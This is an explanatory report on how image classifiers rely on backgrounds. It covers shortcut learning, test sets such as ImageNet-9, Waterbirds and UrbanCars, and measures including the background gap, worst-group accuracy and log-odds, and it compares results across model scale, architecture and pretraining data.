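# How Background Reliance Changes with Model Scale, Architecture and Pretraining Data

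## How backgrounds enter image recognition

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for what is in it, such as "cow" or "violin". Since the early 2010s, the most accurate classifiers have been neural networks, which are functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure tunes these parameters on example images. The standard benchmark is ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

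In a labelled photograph, the foreground is the pixels of the labelled object and the background is all the other pixels. The label describes only the foreground, but classifiers use both. A model's background reliance is how much its predictions depend on the background when the object stays the same. A classifier that relies heavily on the background can do well on test photographs from familiar places and then fail when the object appears somewhere else.

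### Why a background predicts a label

Most photographs of cows include grass because cows graze. Photographers also tend to prefer well-lit subjects in the centre of the frame. Collections such as ImageNet reduce some of this bias by gathering pictures from many people and places, but Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, warned that the context in them can still be strongly biased. They gave the example of a commercial recognition service applied to three photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another cow at the seaside, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

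Grass is a spurious cue for cows, meaning a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but is not part of the object. The term is a little misleading, because the correlation is real and will hold in most photographs of cows.

The usual training procedure does not distinguish an object, such as a cow, from its background, such as grass. For each image in a batch, the network outputs a probability for every class. A loss function then scores the output, most commonly with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Training shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. The loss does not depend on which pixels raised the probability of "cow", so if a detector of grassy texture lowers the loss, training strengthens that detector. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues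 (2020) point out in *Noise or Signal* that any correlation that carries over from training images to test images improves the score, and that backgrounds are a natural source of such correlations. Networks that they trained on pictures without the object could still name its class far more often than chance.

A network that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them may only partly go on to learn the cow itself. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that standard optimisation methods favour simple functions to begin with. They call the result a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In their toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where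 the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network had learned the corners, so it passed an ordinary test easily but dropped to guessing when the shapes changed places. The ordinary test could not expose this because its pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, just as a random split of a photo collection puts cows on grass in both halves.

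### When the background helps and when it misleads

A little probability shows why a classifier should sometimes use the scene. Suppose the choice is between two classes, cow and seal, equally common. If object and scene are independent once the class is fixed (not quite true, but close enough here), the odds that the animal is a cow are a product:

odds of cow = (how much the foreground favours cow) × (how much the background favours cow)

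Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all seal photographs show a beach but only one in a hundred cow photographs does. A beach then favours seal over cow by 50 to 1. If the animal is large and sharp, the foreground might favour cow by 1,000 to 1, so the combined odds, found by multiplying, still favour cow by 20 to 1. If the animal is a distant brown smudge, the foreground might favour cow by only 10 to 1, and the combined odds favour seal by 5 to 1. A neural network does not carry out the calculation in this form, but the logic holds more widely. The background should matter most when the object itself gives weak evidence, and it misleads when the test photographs pair objects and places in different proportions from the training photographs.

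Background helps people recognize small objects much more than large ones. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to type the name of a marked object. When the object was 16 to 32 pixels across in a 1,024 by 1,280 image and everything outside a tight box around it was hidden, the volunteers were right 14% of the time. Showing the full scene multiplied their accuracy by 4.7, compared with only 1.1 for objects of 224 to 288 pixels. Moderately blurring the surroundings did not reduce accuracy, so the gist of a scene seems to be enough.

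Context also misleads people when the scene is wrong. Volunteers were less accurate when the object was pasted into a photograph from another class than when it had no background at all. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) reports that people were worse at naming an object enlarged to two, three or four times its size while its surroundings stayed the same, although larger objects are normally easier to name. People use context too, so using it is not in itself a defect. However, Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context disrupts human judgements much less than those of networks.

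Reliance on backgrounds hurts an image classifier when it is used in a new place. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, and its error rate rose from 19% at the training sites to 41% at new sites in the same region. Backgrounds don't explain the whole increase, because lighting and camera type also differ between sites. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered both error rates, but the rate at new sites was still more than twice the rate at the training sites.

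### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the comparisons involve two families of network. The first, the convolutional network, applies small filters across the whole image. Filters in early layers respond to local patterns such as an edge or a patch of fur, and filters in later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. The most common design, the ResNet, averages its final features over all positions and passes the average to the classifier. If a cow fills a tenth of the image and a field fills the rest, the average includes features from both.

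A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16. The model turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. It then passes the vectors through layers of attention. Each layer compares every vector with every other, converts the similarities into weights that sum to one, and computes new vectors as weighted averages. One extra vector, the class token, corresponds to no part of the image. It gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the classifier uses only its final state.

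Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn nearly all of this from data, but it can combine distant parts of the image from the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads already attend to most of the image in the lowest layers.

These descriptions are compatible with either high or low background reliance. Attention could let the class token pick out the cow and ignore the field, or it could let the field influence every computation. Architecture does rule out some shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have learned the corner rule for stars and moons. But grass is a texture that both convolutional networks and transformers can detect anywhere in the frame, so neither architecture rules it out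 as a shortcut. Even detecting the object well may not be enough for a correct prediction. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) describes cases in a vision transformer where many patches point to the right object but the final prediction is still wrong.

### Labels, self-supervision and captions

A network of either family can learn from three kinds of signal. In supervised training, the signal is a label that a person or automatic system has assigned to each image from a fixed list of classes, and the loss is the cross-entropy described above.

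Self-supervised training uses no labels and takes its task from the images themselves. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025), from Meta, takes two large and eight small crops from each photograph and trains the network to give matching outputs for crops of the same photograph. The network also learns to predict its own internal description of patches hidden from it. Because a crop of a cow's head and a crop of the meadow can come from the same photograph, this training may tie objects to their usual surroundings. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does so more or less than training with labels.

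Image-text models learn from pictures with their captions. CLIP, the OpenAI model that made this approach famous, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). Its image encoder and text encoder each output a vector. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then raises the similarity (the cosine of the angle between the vectors) of the true pairs and lowers that of all the others. Captions often name the setting as well as the object, as in "a cow on the beach", so representing both can help the model match images to captions. This could help it distinguish the object from the setting, or it could simply make the setting more prominent in its representation.

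Models can also combine training signals, as *TIPSv2* (2026), an image-text model, does with the caption objective and self-supervised ones. Its training set is no larger than those of some older models.

| Training set | Images | Signal | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | labels, 1,000 classes | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | labels, 21,000 classes | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
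| JFT-300M (internal to Google) | 303 million | labels, 18,000 classes | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| Filtered part of the web collection WebLI | 116 million | captions and self-supervision | *TIPSv2* |
| CLIP's web collection | 400 million | captions | Radford and colleagues |
| LVD-1689M, one part of DINOv3's data | 1,689 million | self-supervision | Siméoni and colleagues |

At the top end, Siméoni and colleagues say two other recent image-text models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, were trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. That figure probably includes repeated passes over the same pairs.

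### Putting a pretrained model to use

Training on one of the large datasets is usually only the first stage, called pretraining. There are three common ways to turn the pretrained model into a classifier for a particular task, and they differ in how much of the model is trained on that task's photographs.

Zero-shot classification uses none of those photographs. An image-text model encodes the image and the name or description of each class, then picks the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Any link it makes between cows and grass must therefore come from pretraining.

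To train a linear probe, researchers freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its output features, using labelled images from the task. The classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the features, and it can give more weight to those that describe the background if the background helps predict the labels in those images. Self-supervised models need at least this step because they have no text encoder to process class names, so their scores always reflect a labelled dataset as well as the pretraining.

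Fine-tuning also continues training the network's own weights. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, for example, replace the old output layer with a new one that has one output per class in the new task, then train the whole network, often on higher-resolution images. This can improve the features for the task, but it can also make them encode the task's background correlations. The same pretrained network can thus show three different degrees of background reliance depending on how it is used, so a claim about "CLIP" or "DINOv3" means little unless it specifies the use.

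### What "scale" can mean

People say that a model is larger, or that vision models have scaled up, and may mean any of four things.

The simplest measure of model scale is the number of parameters. The first vision transformers came in sizes of 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion, compared with 1.1 billion for its predecessor, DINOv2.

Adding more training images of the same kind does not weaken the correlation between background and label. If 95% of cow photographs show grass, a similar collection a thousand times larger will still show grass in 95% of them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. However, the larger collection also contains a thousand times as many cows on beaches, and in those images there is no grass to predict the label,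 only the animal itself.

A dataset's variety and curation (how its images are chosen) can change while the number of images stays the same or even falls. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs with 500,000 different queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each, to keep common subjects from dominating. Siméoni and colleagues grouped about 17 billion Instagram images by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups to get 1,689 million. In a short trial run, their final mixture of data gave better features than the raw pool.

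Test accuracy depends on model scale, architecture and pretraining data, as well as many other factors, such as the length of training. Researchers often rank models by accuracy, so a finding that "better models rely less on backgrounds" could have almost any cause.

In practice, model size and the amount of pretraining data rise together. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their Large transformer did worse than their Base one after pretraining on ImageNet alone and about the same after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and that larger models showed their full benefit only with JFT's 303 million images. Since training a huge transformer on a small dataset doesn't help much, the huge ones have nearly always had more data as well. Separating the effects of size and data requires comparing models that differ in only one of them.

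A model can get better at classifying objects on misleading backgrounds without relying on the background any less. Suppose an old model classifies the blurred cow on the beach as a seal and a new one gets it right. In the odds calculation, the weight of the beach may have fallen from 50 to 1 against cow to 4 to 1, which is less than the foreground's 10 to 1 in favor. Or the beach may still count 50 to 1 against cow, while the new model extracts so much more information from the blurred foreground that it now counts 1,000 to 1 in favor. Only the first change reduces background reliance. The second reduces errors of every kind, on pastures as well as beaches, and the model will fail on the beach again when the cow is small enough or sufficiently hidden behind a rock. The background gap, which is the accuracy lost when an object moves from a background of its own class to one of a random class,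 can narrow in either case.

A model with more parameters, more training images, more varied data or higher accuracy may depend less on the background, or it may only make fewer errors overall. The earliest and latest evidence in this report does not point to a simple answer. Xiao and colleagues concluded in 2020 that more accurate models exploited background correlations more but also withstood background changes better. In 2026, Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models from both families, including image-text models, and every one still lost accuracy as the background became less related to the object.

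## Measures of background reliance

An ideal test of background reliance would change the scene behind an object, leave the object alone and see whether the model's prediction changes. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this, because a cow photographed on a beach is usually a different animal from one photographed in a pasture, with a different pose, distance and lighting. Researchers therefore paste the same object into new scenes, corrupt one part of an image at a time, or try to identify which part of an image a model used. These methods produce different measures, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

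### Building the test images

Xiao and colleagues built the ImageNet-9 test set by sorting ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images in each. They used GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, to separate each object's pixels from its surroundings, starting from the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects in ImageNet. They then checked the test images by hand and removed bad cut-outs, including those that included much of the original background.

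Removing the object leaves a hole in the photograph. To fill it, the researchers took the largest rectangular strip of the image outside the box, tiled it over the whole frame and copied the missing region from the result. A neural network could have filled the hole more naturally, but it might have put the object back. For example, a network trained on many photographs of insects on flowers might fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

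The last step is to paste a cut-out onto the filled background of another photograph. Pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes a thin rim of the old scene, so a model may fail on the new image because of these flaws rather than the new scene. A control image has the same flaws, but its background comes from another photograph of the object's own class. In one case, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.3% of the untouched photographs, 89.9% of the images with a background from the object's own class, and 75.6% of those with a background from a random class. Accuracy fell by 20.7 percentage points in total, but 6.4 of those points were already lost when the new background came from the object's own class.

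### Changing the background and removing the object

The background gap uses only the two pasted sets:

background gap = accuracy on own-class backgrounds − accuracy on random-class backgrounds

For that ResNet-50, the gap is 89.9 − 75.6 = 14.3 points. The subtraction removes the effect of pasting only if pasting does equal harm in both sets, and it may not. Backgrounds matter more when the object gives weak evidence, so a model that handles rough edges poorly will rely more on the background and may show a larger gap on pasted images than on real ones. A leftover rim of grass around a cow narrows the gap because it favours the right answer in both sets.

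ImageNet-9's nine coarse classes also affect the result. Mistakes between breeds do not count as errors, because a classifier that takes a terrier for a spaniel is still right about "dog". And since "dog" and "carnivore" are separate classes, some backgrounds counted as mismatched suit the object. When Xiao and colleagues trained on 144 fine classes instead of nine coarse ones, using the same number of images, the gap shrank by 2.3 points.

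Background-only accuracy is simpler:

background-only accuracy = correct predictions on images without the object ÷ all such images

With nine equally common classes, guessing gives 11% accuracy. Accuracy above that should come from the scene, but the hole left by the object can also reveal its class. A ResNet-50 trained only on objects against black still scored about 23% on background-only images. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the box, since fish and insects fill the frame differently from vehicles. Removing the object along its outline reveals more, because it leaves a silhouette. The ResNet-50 with the 14.3-point gap recognised 56% of images in which the object was a black silhouette, against 34% when a black rectangle covered the whole box. Some photographs showed two dogs but had a box around only one, so a whole dog remained in the background until the researchers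 removed those images.

Even without leaks, background-only accuracy measures how much class information a model can get from a scene, not how much the model uses that information when the object is also present.

### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Another approach puts the correlation into the training data, then tests models on images that break it. Sagawa et al. (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of an annotated photo collection, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and the rest "landbird", and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on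 land and water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes of these sets as 1,199 and 5,794 images.

Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the measure is the accuracy on the worst of them:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g ÷ images in g)

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average is high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training data, so the familiar combinations get 95% of the weight.

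Worst-group accuracy depends on more than the background and is very sensitive to the details of training. The same network, trained on the same images, fell to 21.3% on its worst group with a much stronger penalty on large parameters and to 6.7% with early stopping, although its average accuracy never dropped below 93%. Two architectures are thus hard to compare on Waterbirds unless their training matches closely. Waterbirds are also a minority of the training set, about 1,100 of 4,795 images if the 56 on land backgrounds are 5% of them, which may explain some of the errors on waterbirds in forests. Some labels are wrong too, since three species labeled as waterbirds are landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) cites these label errors to explain why two methods had higher worst-group accuracy on a deliberately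 harder version of the dataset than on the original.

UrbanCars, a dataset from 2023, adds a second cue, an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. Each image is a collage of a car, an urban or rural background, and one of these objects, and the task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) used the dataset to compare 194 image-text models by their performance on the worst of eight groups, one for each combination of car type, background type and object type. In the training images, each cue matches the class 95% of the time, independently of the other (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026), so neither cue matches in only about one image in 400.

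The worst group is usually the one in which both cues mislead, so its accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports the separate effects for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, which was 98.5% accurate on a mix of images like the training data. A misleading background alone lowered accuracy by 8.3 points and a misleading object alone by 10.1, but the two together lowered it by 61.4, and the worst-group accuracy was 20.0%. The odds calculation for the cow and the seal shows how this can happen. Suppose the car itself favours the right class by 1,000 to 1 and each cue favours the wrong one by 50 to 1. One misleading cue leaves odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right answer, but two leave odds of 2.5 to 1 against it.

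Swapping only the background layer is a cleaner test on the same images. The collage comes in layers, so *Inference Dynamics* can replace the scene and keep the car, its pose and size, and the extra object unchanged. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, an exact swap of this kind changed 22.9% of the ResNet-50's predictions. That is much more than the 8.3-point loss, perhaps because the background often determines the prediction when the extra object is already misleading.

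Worst-group accuracy is also subject to sampling error. The UrbanCars test set has 1,000 images, or 125 per group if the groups are equal. A model whose true accuracy on a group is 60% will vary by about 4 points either way by chance, and taking the minimum over eight groups tends to select one whose score is low by chance. A 5-point difference in worst-group accuracy between two models may therefore mean very little.

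### Noise on the object or on the background

Pasting is unnecessary if the object stays where it is and researchers spoil part of the image instead. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into ten classes, and called the set RIVAL10. For each test image they made one version with random noise on the object's pixels only and another with noise of the same strength on all the other pixels. Call the resulting accuracies A_fg (noise on the foreground) and A_bg (noise on the background), and their mean M. The relative foreground sensitivity is

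RFS = (A_bg − A_fg) ÷ (2 × min(M, 1 − M))

The numerator of RFS is accuracy with noise on the background minus accuracy with noise on the object, so it is positive if noise on the object does more damage. The denominator is the largest difference possible for the mean of the two accuracies. If the mean is 70%, the accuracies can be at most 60 points apart, at 100% and 40%, and 2 × min(0.7, 0.3) is 0.6. RFS therefore runs from −1 to 1, and a model that is very robust to noise in general does not automatically get a high score. The experiments used seven noise levels, with new noise drawn ten times per image at each level. RFS was also computed for single images, with the probability that the model gives to the true class in place of accuracy. These scores identified photographs on which noise in the background did more harm than noise on the object.

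Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is a relative measure, and it becomes unstable when accuracy under noise is close to 0% or 100%. A model that scores 99% with noise on the background and 97% with noise on the object is barely affected by either, but its RFS is 0.5. A more basic limit is that noise only hides evidence. Noise over a pasture makes the grass harder to see, while a beach behind a cow is evidence for a seal, so a model might do well under noise and still misclassify the cow on the beach. Noise of equal strength per pixel also adds up to more disturbance in a larger region, though Moayeri and colleagues got similar results when they equalised the total.

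Grad-CAM, an older method than RFS, uses a network's gradients to draw a heat map of the regions that influenced a prediction. When the two methods were compared, the heat maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree in all the models, even though RFS differed widely. A heat map that closely matches the object is therefore weak evidence that the model would ignore the background.

### Common places, uncommon places and the source of an error

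Photographs of the same species in usual and unusual places avoid artificial images altogether:

drop = accuracy in common places − accuracy in uncommon places

CounterAnimal, a collection of animal photographs, is the main test of this kind for image-text models. Its images have no rough edges or tiled holes, but its easy and hard halves show different animals. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) point out in *Concept Regions Matter* that the flamingos, for example, have different poses in the two halves. The split also reflects CLIP's own accuracy, so some of CLIP's drop in accuracy between the halves comes from how they were constructed.

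Agarwal and colleagues developed Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI) to identify which errors the background actually causes. It works on image-text models with a vision transformer and has five steps.

1. **Cluster the patches.** The image encoder produces a vector for every patch, 196 of them in the model they mostly used. A clustering algorithm (K-means) groups similar vectors, so one cluster might cover a cow, another the sand and another the sky. Their illustrations use seven clusters.
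2. **Block attention to one cluster.** CCI sets the attention scores for all patches in the chosen cluster to minus infinity, in every layer, which makes their weights zero. The class token can no longer gather information from those patches, while the pixels stay as they were.
3. **Record the fall in similarity.** If s is the normal similarity between the image vector and the vector of a label, and s_k is the similarity with cluster k blocked, the fall is Δ_k = s − s_k.
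4. **Draw the map.** Each patch gets the weight of its cluster, Δ_k divided by the sum of the falls over all clusters.
5. **Compare the map with masks.** A text-guided segmentation program, GroundedSAM, outlines the objects. For each wrong prediction, the researchers make the map for the label that the model wrongly chose and measure how far it overlaps with the object mask and with the background mask. An error whose map matches the background better counts as background-driven.

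The measure is then

background-driven share = errors traced to the background ÷ all errors

Some evidence supports the maps' accuracy. Replacing pixels with noise, most important first, reduced CLIP's accuracy faster with CCI's ranking than with the rankings from competing methods. The segmentation masks also closely matched those in an existing annotated dataset, with an overlap of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

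On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a 14.5-point drop in accuracy. The method classed 6.2% of the errors in the easy half and 7.3% in the hard half as background-driven. These errors are about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in the two halves, respectively, so the background would explain roughly 1.4 of the 14.5 points. Most of the other errors were confusions between animals that look alike.

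That estimate is probably too low. The prompt for the masks includes the words "foreground objects", so a bucket next to the animal counts as foreground even though it isn't part of the labelled object. CCI also blocks one cluster at a time, so if the sand and the sea both suggest a seal, blocking either may change little, and neither will look important. And because the measure covers only errors, it leaves out correct answers that the model got from the scene, such as a bird that CLIP recognised by the water around it. However, the method may also overstate background reliance in some cases, because a patch at the edge of a small object contains both object and background, and attention to the object may be mistaken for attention to the background.

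The share of errors that come from the background also depends on how many other errors the model makes. Suppose a model makes 200 errors, of which 20 come from the background. If a better version corrects 100 of the others, the share rises from 10% to 20%, even though the number of background-driven errors stays the same.

### One model under six measures

The invented model in this table has taken all the tests.

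| Measure | Accuracies or counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background gap | 92% on own-class backgrounds, 88% on random-class | 4 points |
| Background-only accuracy | 50% without the object (guessing: 11%) | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 98%, 96%, 90% and 80% in the four groups | 80% |
| Relative foreground sensitivity | 90% with noise on the background, 50% with noise on the object | 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67 |
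| Drop from common to uncommon places | 90% and 80% | 10 points |
| Background-driven share | 20 of 200 errors | 10% |

This model has high background-only accuracy, naming the missing object half the time, but a small background gap, losing only 4 points when the background is swapped for one from another class. It may have learned a great deal about which scenes go with which classes, but recognise the objects so well that the scene rarely changes its answer. Background-only accuracy is the better guide to whether the model has learned the correlation between cows and grass, while the gap is the better guide to whether it will fail on a cow on a beach, at least for objects as large and clear as those in the test set.

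### Differences, ratios and log-odds

A comparison between models raises one more problem, because the same pair of accuracies can be compared in three ways. The gap is a difference in points. The error ratio divides the error rate on mismatched backgrounds by the error rate on matching ones. The log-odds of an accuracy a are ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), and one can subtract those instead of the accuracies themselves. Here is the invented model between a weaker and a stronger one:

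| Model | Matching background | Mismatched background | Difference | Error ratio | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 | 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 |
| Invented | 92% | 88% | 4 points | 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 | 2.44 − 1.99 = 0.45 |
| Stronger | 98% | 95% | 3 points | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 | 3.89 − 2.94 = 0.95 |

Background reliance measured in percentage points falls steadily as the models improve. The error ratio stays level and then rises, and the log-odds measure dips slightly and then more than doubles. A paper could therefore conclude that better models rely on backgrounds less if it reported only percentage points, or more if it reported only the error ratio.

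The accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds tends to shrink near 100% because there is less room for it. A model that is right on 95% of mismatched images cannot have a gap of more than 5 points. If a matching background doubles the odds of a correct answer, a model at 50% accuracy goes from odds of 1:1 to 2:1, and its accuracy rises by 17 points to 67%. A model at 95% goes from 19:1 to 38:1, and its accuracy rises by only 2.4 points. The background has the same influence in both cases, increasing the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69.

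The error ratio has the opposite bias. A weak model that is wrong on 60% of matching images cannot have a ratio above 1.67, because its error rate cannot exceed 100%, whereas a very accurate model can have a much larger ratio. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them the fairest of the three measures for comparing models of very different accuracy. They are still approximate, because a model's accuracy is an average over thousands of easy and hard images, and a background that doubles the odds of a correct answer on each image will not exactly double the odds calculated from that average.

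Both the error ratio and the log-odds are unstable when a model makes few errors. In a test of 1,000 images, the stronger model's ratio of 2.5 comes from 50 errors against 20. If ten of the errors in each set were due to mislabelled photographs, correcting the labels would leave 40 against 10 and raise the ratio to 4. An alternative is to compare a model with others of the same ordinary accuracy, which is the idea behind effective robustness.

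## Supervised ImageNet classifiers of rising accuracy

ImageNet accuracy is the usual measure of progress in image classification, and some of that progress could come from better use of backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues tested this in 2020 with their ImageNet-9 test images and concluded that more accurate models "tend to depend on backgrounds less". Their results support that conclusion when measured in percentage points, but give it little support on the other two scales.

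### Ten networks on ImageNet-9

The comparison covers ten convolutional networks. Five had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and their accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test ranged from 67.9%, for a small network called MobileNet-v3s, to 80.0%. The other five learned only the nine coarse classes of ImageNet-9, from about 180,000 ImageNet photographs. Each network classified the 4,050 test photographs and their altered versions, including those with the object pasted onto a background from its own class or from a random class.

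The table gives the results from the June 2020 version of the paper for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The last three columns are computed from the two accuracies on pasted images.

| ImageNet accuracy | Own-class background | Random-class background | Gap | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% (MobileNet-v3s) | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 points | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 points | 1.59 | 0.62 |
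| 77.6% (ResNet-50) | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 1.34 | 0.37 |
| 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 points | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 points | 1.53 | 0.52 |

The networks trained on only nine classes have larger gaps. Their ordinary accuracy is measured on unmodified ImageNet-9 photographs, so it is not comparable with the first column above.

| ImageNet-9 accuracy | Own-class background | Random-class background | Gap | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
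|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 points | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 95.7% | 86.7% | 69.4% | 17.3 points | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| 96.3% (ResNet-50) | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 2.42 | 1.06 |
| 97.2% | 90.6% | 78.0% | 12.6 points | 2.34 | 1.00 |
| 97.6% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 points | 2.44 | 1.05 |

The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 repeats the claim about accurate models in its abstract.

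### The trend on the other two scales

The gap shrinks in both groups when measured in percentage points, from 13.6 to 7.8 in the first and from 22.0 to 13.0 in the second, nine-class group. The error ratio, however, is slightly higher for the strongest ImageNet network than for MobileNet-v3s in the first group, and it rises from 1.92 to 2.44 in the second. The log-odds gap falls slightly in the first group and stays at about 1 in the second.

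The error rates explain the disagreement. MobileNet-v3s misclassified 30.3% of the images with own-class backgrounds and 43.9% of those with random-class backgrounds, while the strongest ImageNet network misclassified 14.6% and 22.4%. Because both error rates roughly halved, the difference between them shrank from 13.6 to 7.8 percentage points, but their ratio changed little, from 1.45 to 1.53. A network that made fewer errors of every kind, without relying less on backgrounds, would produce the same pattern.

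Replacing a random-class background with one from the object's own class multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8 for MobileNet-v3s and about 1.7 for the strongest network. This difference is within sampling error, which is roughly ±0.05 in each network's log-odds gap with 4,050 images per version, assuming the images are independent.

ResNet-50 is the exception, with a log-odds gap of 0.37. It is only 0.4 points more accurate on ImageNet than the network above it in the table, but its gap is half as large. Five networks are too few to establish a trend when two of nearly equal accuracy can differ this much. Xiao and colleagues fit lines through a larger set of ImageNet models and also found the gap closing, but they measured it in percentage points, not log-odds.

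More accurate models therefore depend less on backgrounds in a practical sense, because they lose fewer correct answers when animals are photographed in unusual places. But the results from these ten networks give little evidence that the background influences a more accurate model's answers less.

### What the networks know about scenes

Background-only accuracy generally rises with ordinary accuracy. Among the ImageNet networks, it rose from 15.7% for the weakest, MobileNet-v3s, to 20.6% for the strongest, though the second weakest scored only 11.9%. In the nine-class group, it rose steadily from 41.5% to 45.7%. The better networks had therefore learned more about which scenes go with which classes, but they improved much more on the objects themselves. Between the weakest and strongest ImageNet networks, accuracy rose 21.5 points on random-class backgrounds and 4.9 points on backgrounds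 alone.

Xiao and colleagues suggested two explanations for the rise. Networks may need the background to reach their reported accuracies, or the training method or architecture may bias them towards background features even when they could be as accurate without them. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

The two groups are hard to compare on background-only accuracy. The nine coarse classes cover 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other 630 include scenes such as "seashore". A network trained on all of ImageNet may correctly recognise an empty beach and still be scored as wrong, depending on how the test maps its predictions to the nine classes.

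The gap combines how much backgrounds help and how much they hurt. The nine-class ResNet-50 scored 84.1% on objects cut out and shown against black, 89.9% with a background from the object's own class, and 75.6% with one from a random class. Measured from the black-background score, 5.8 points of its 14.3-point gap are help and 8.5 are harm. Black is itself an unusual background, so it is not a perfectly neutral baseline.

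Xiao and colleagues estimated that a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set of about 45,000 photographs relies on the background for about 35% of the test photographs. These were the photographs it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a background from a random class. The estimate overstates the network's reliance on backgrounds. Its accuracy fell from 86.0% on untouched photographs to 73.8% when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, so about 12 points of the loss came from the pasting and not from a misleading scene.

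They also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that made a network predict the background's class. One insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects. Most insect backgrounds did this far less often, so the 87.5% applies to an adversary who can choose the background and is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary change of background would fool the network.

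### Why ImageNet training leaves a smaller gap

The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet has a gap of 6.0 points, compared with 14.3 for the one trained on nine classes. The difference holds on every scale, with log-odds gaps of 0.37 and 1.06 respectively. Training on all of ImageNet appears at first to make a network much more robust to misleading backgrounds.

The accuracies behind the gaps suggest that the ImageNet networks gain less from own-class backgrounds but are no better at recognising objects on random-class ones. The two networks are almost level on random-class backgrounds, at 76.3% for the ImageNet network and 75.6% for the nine-class one, but on own-class backgrounds the ImageNet network scores 82.3% and the nine-class network 89.9%. Wide ResNet-50x2, a ResNet with wider layers, is the only other design in both groups. Its ImageNet version is worse on random-class backgrounds,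 at 73.0% against 78.0%.

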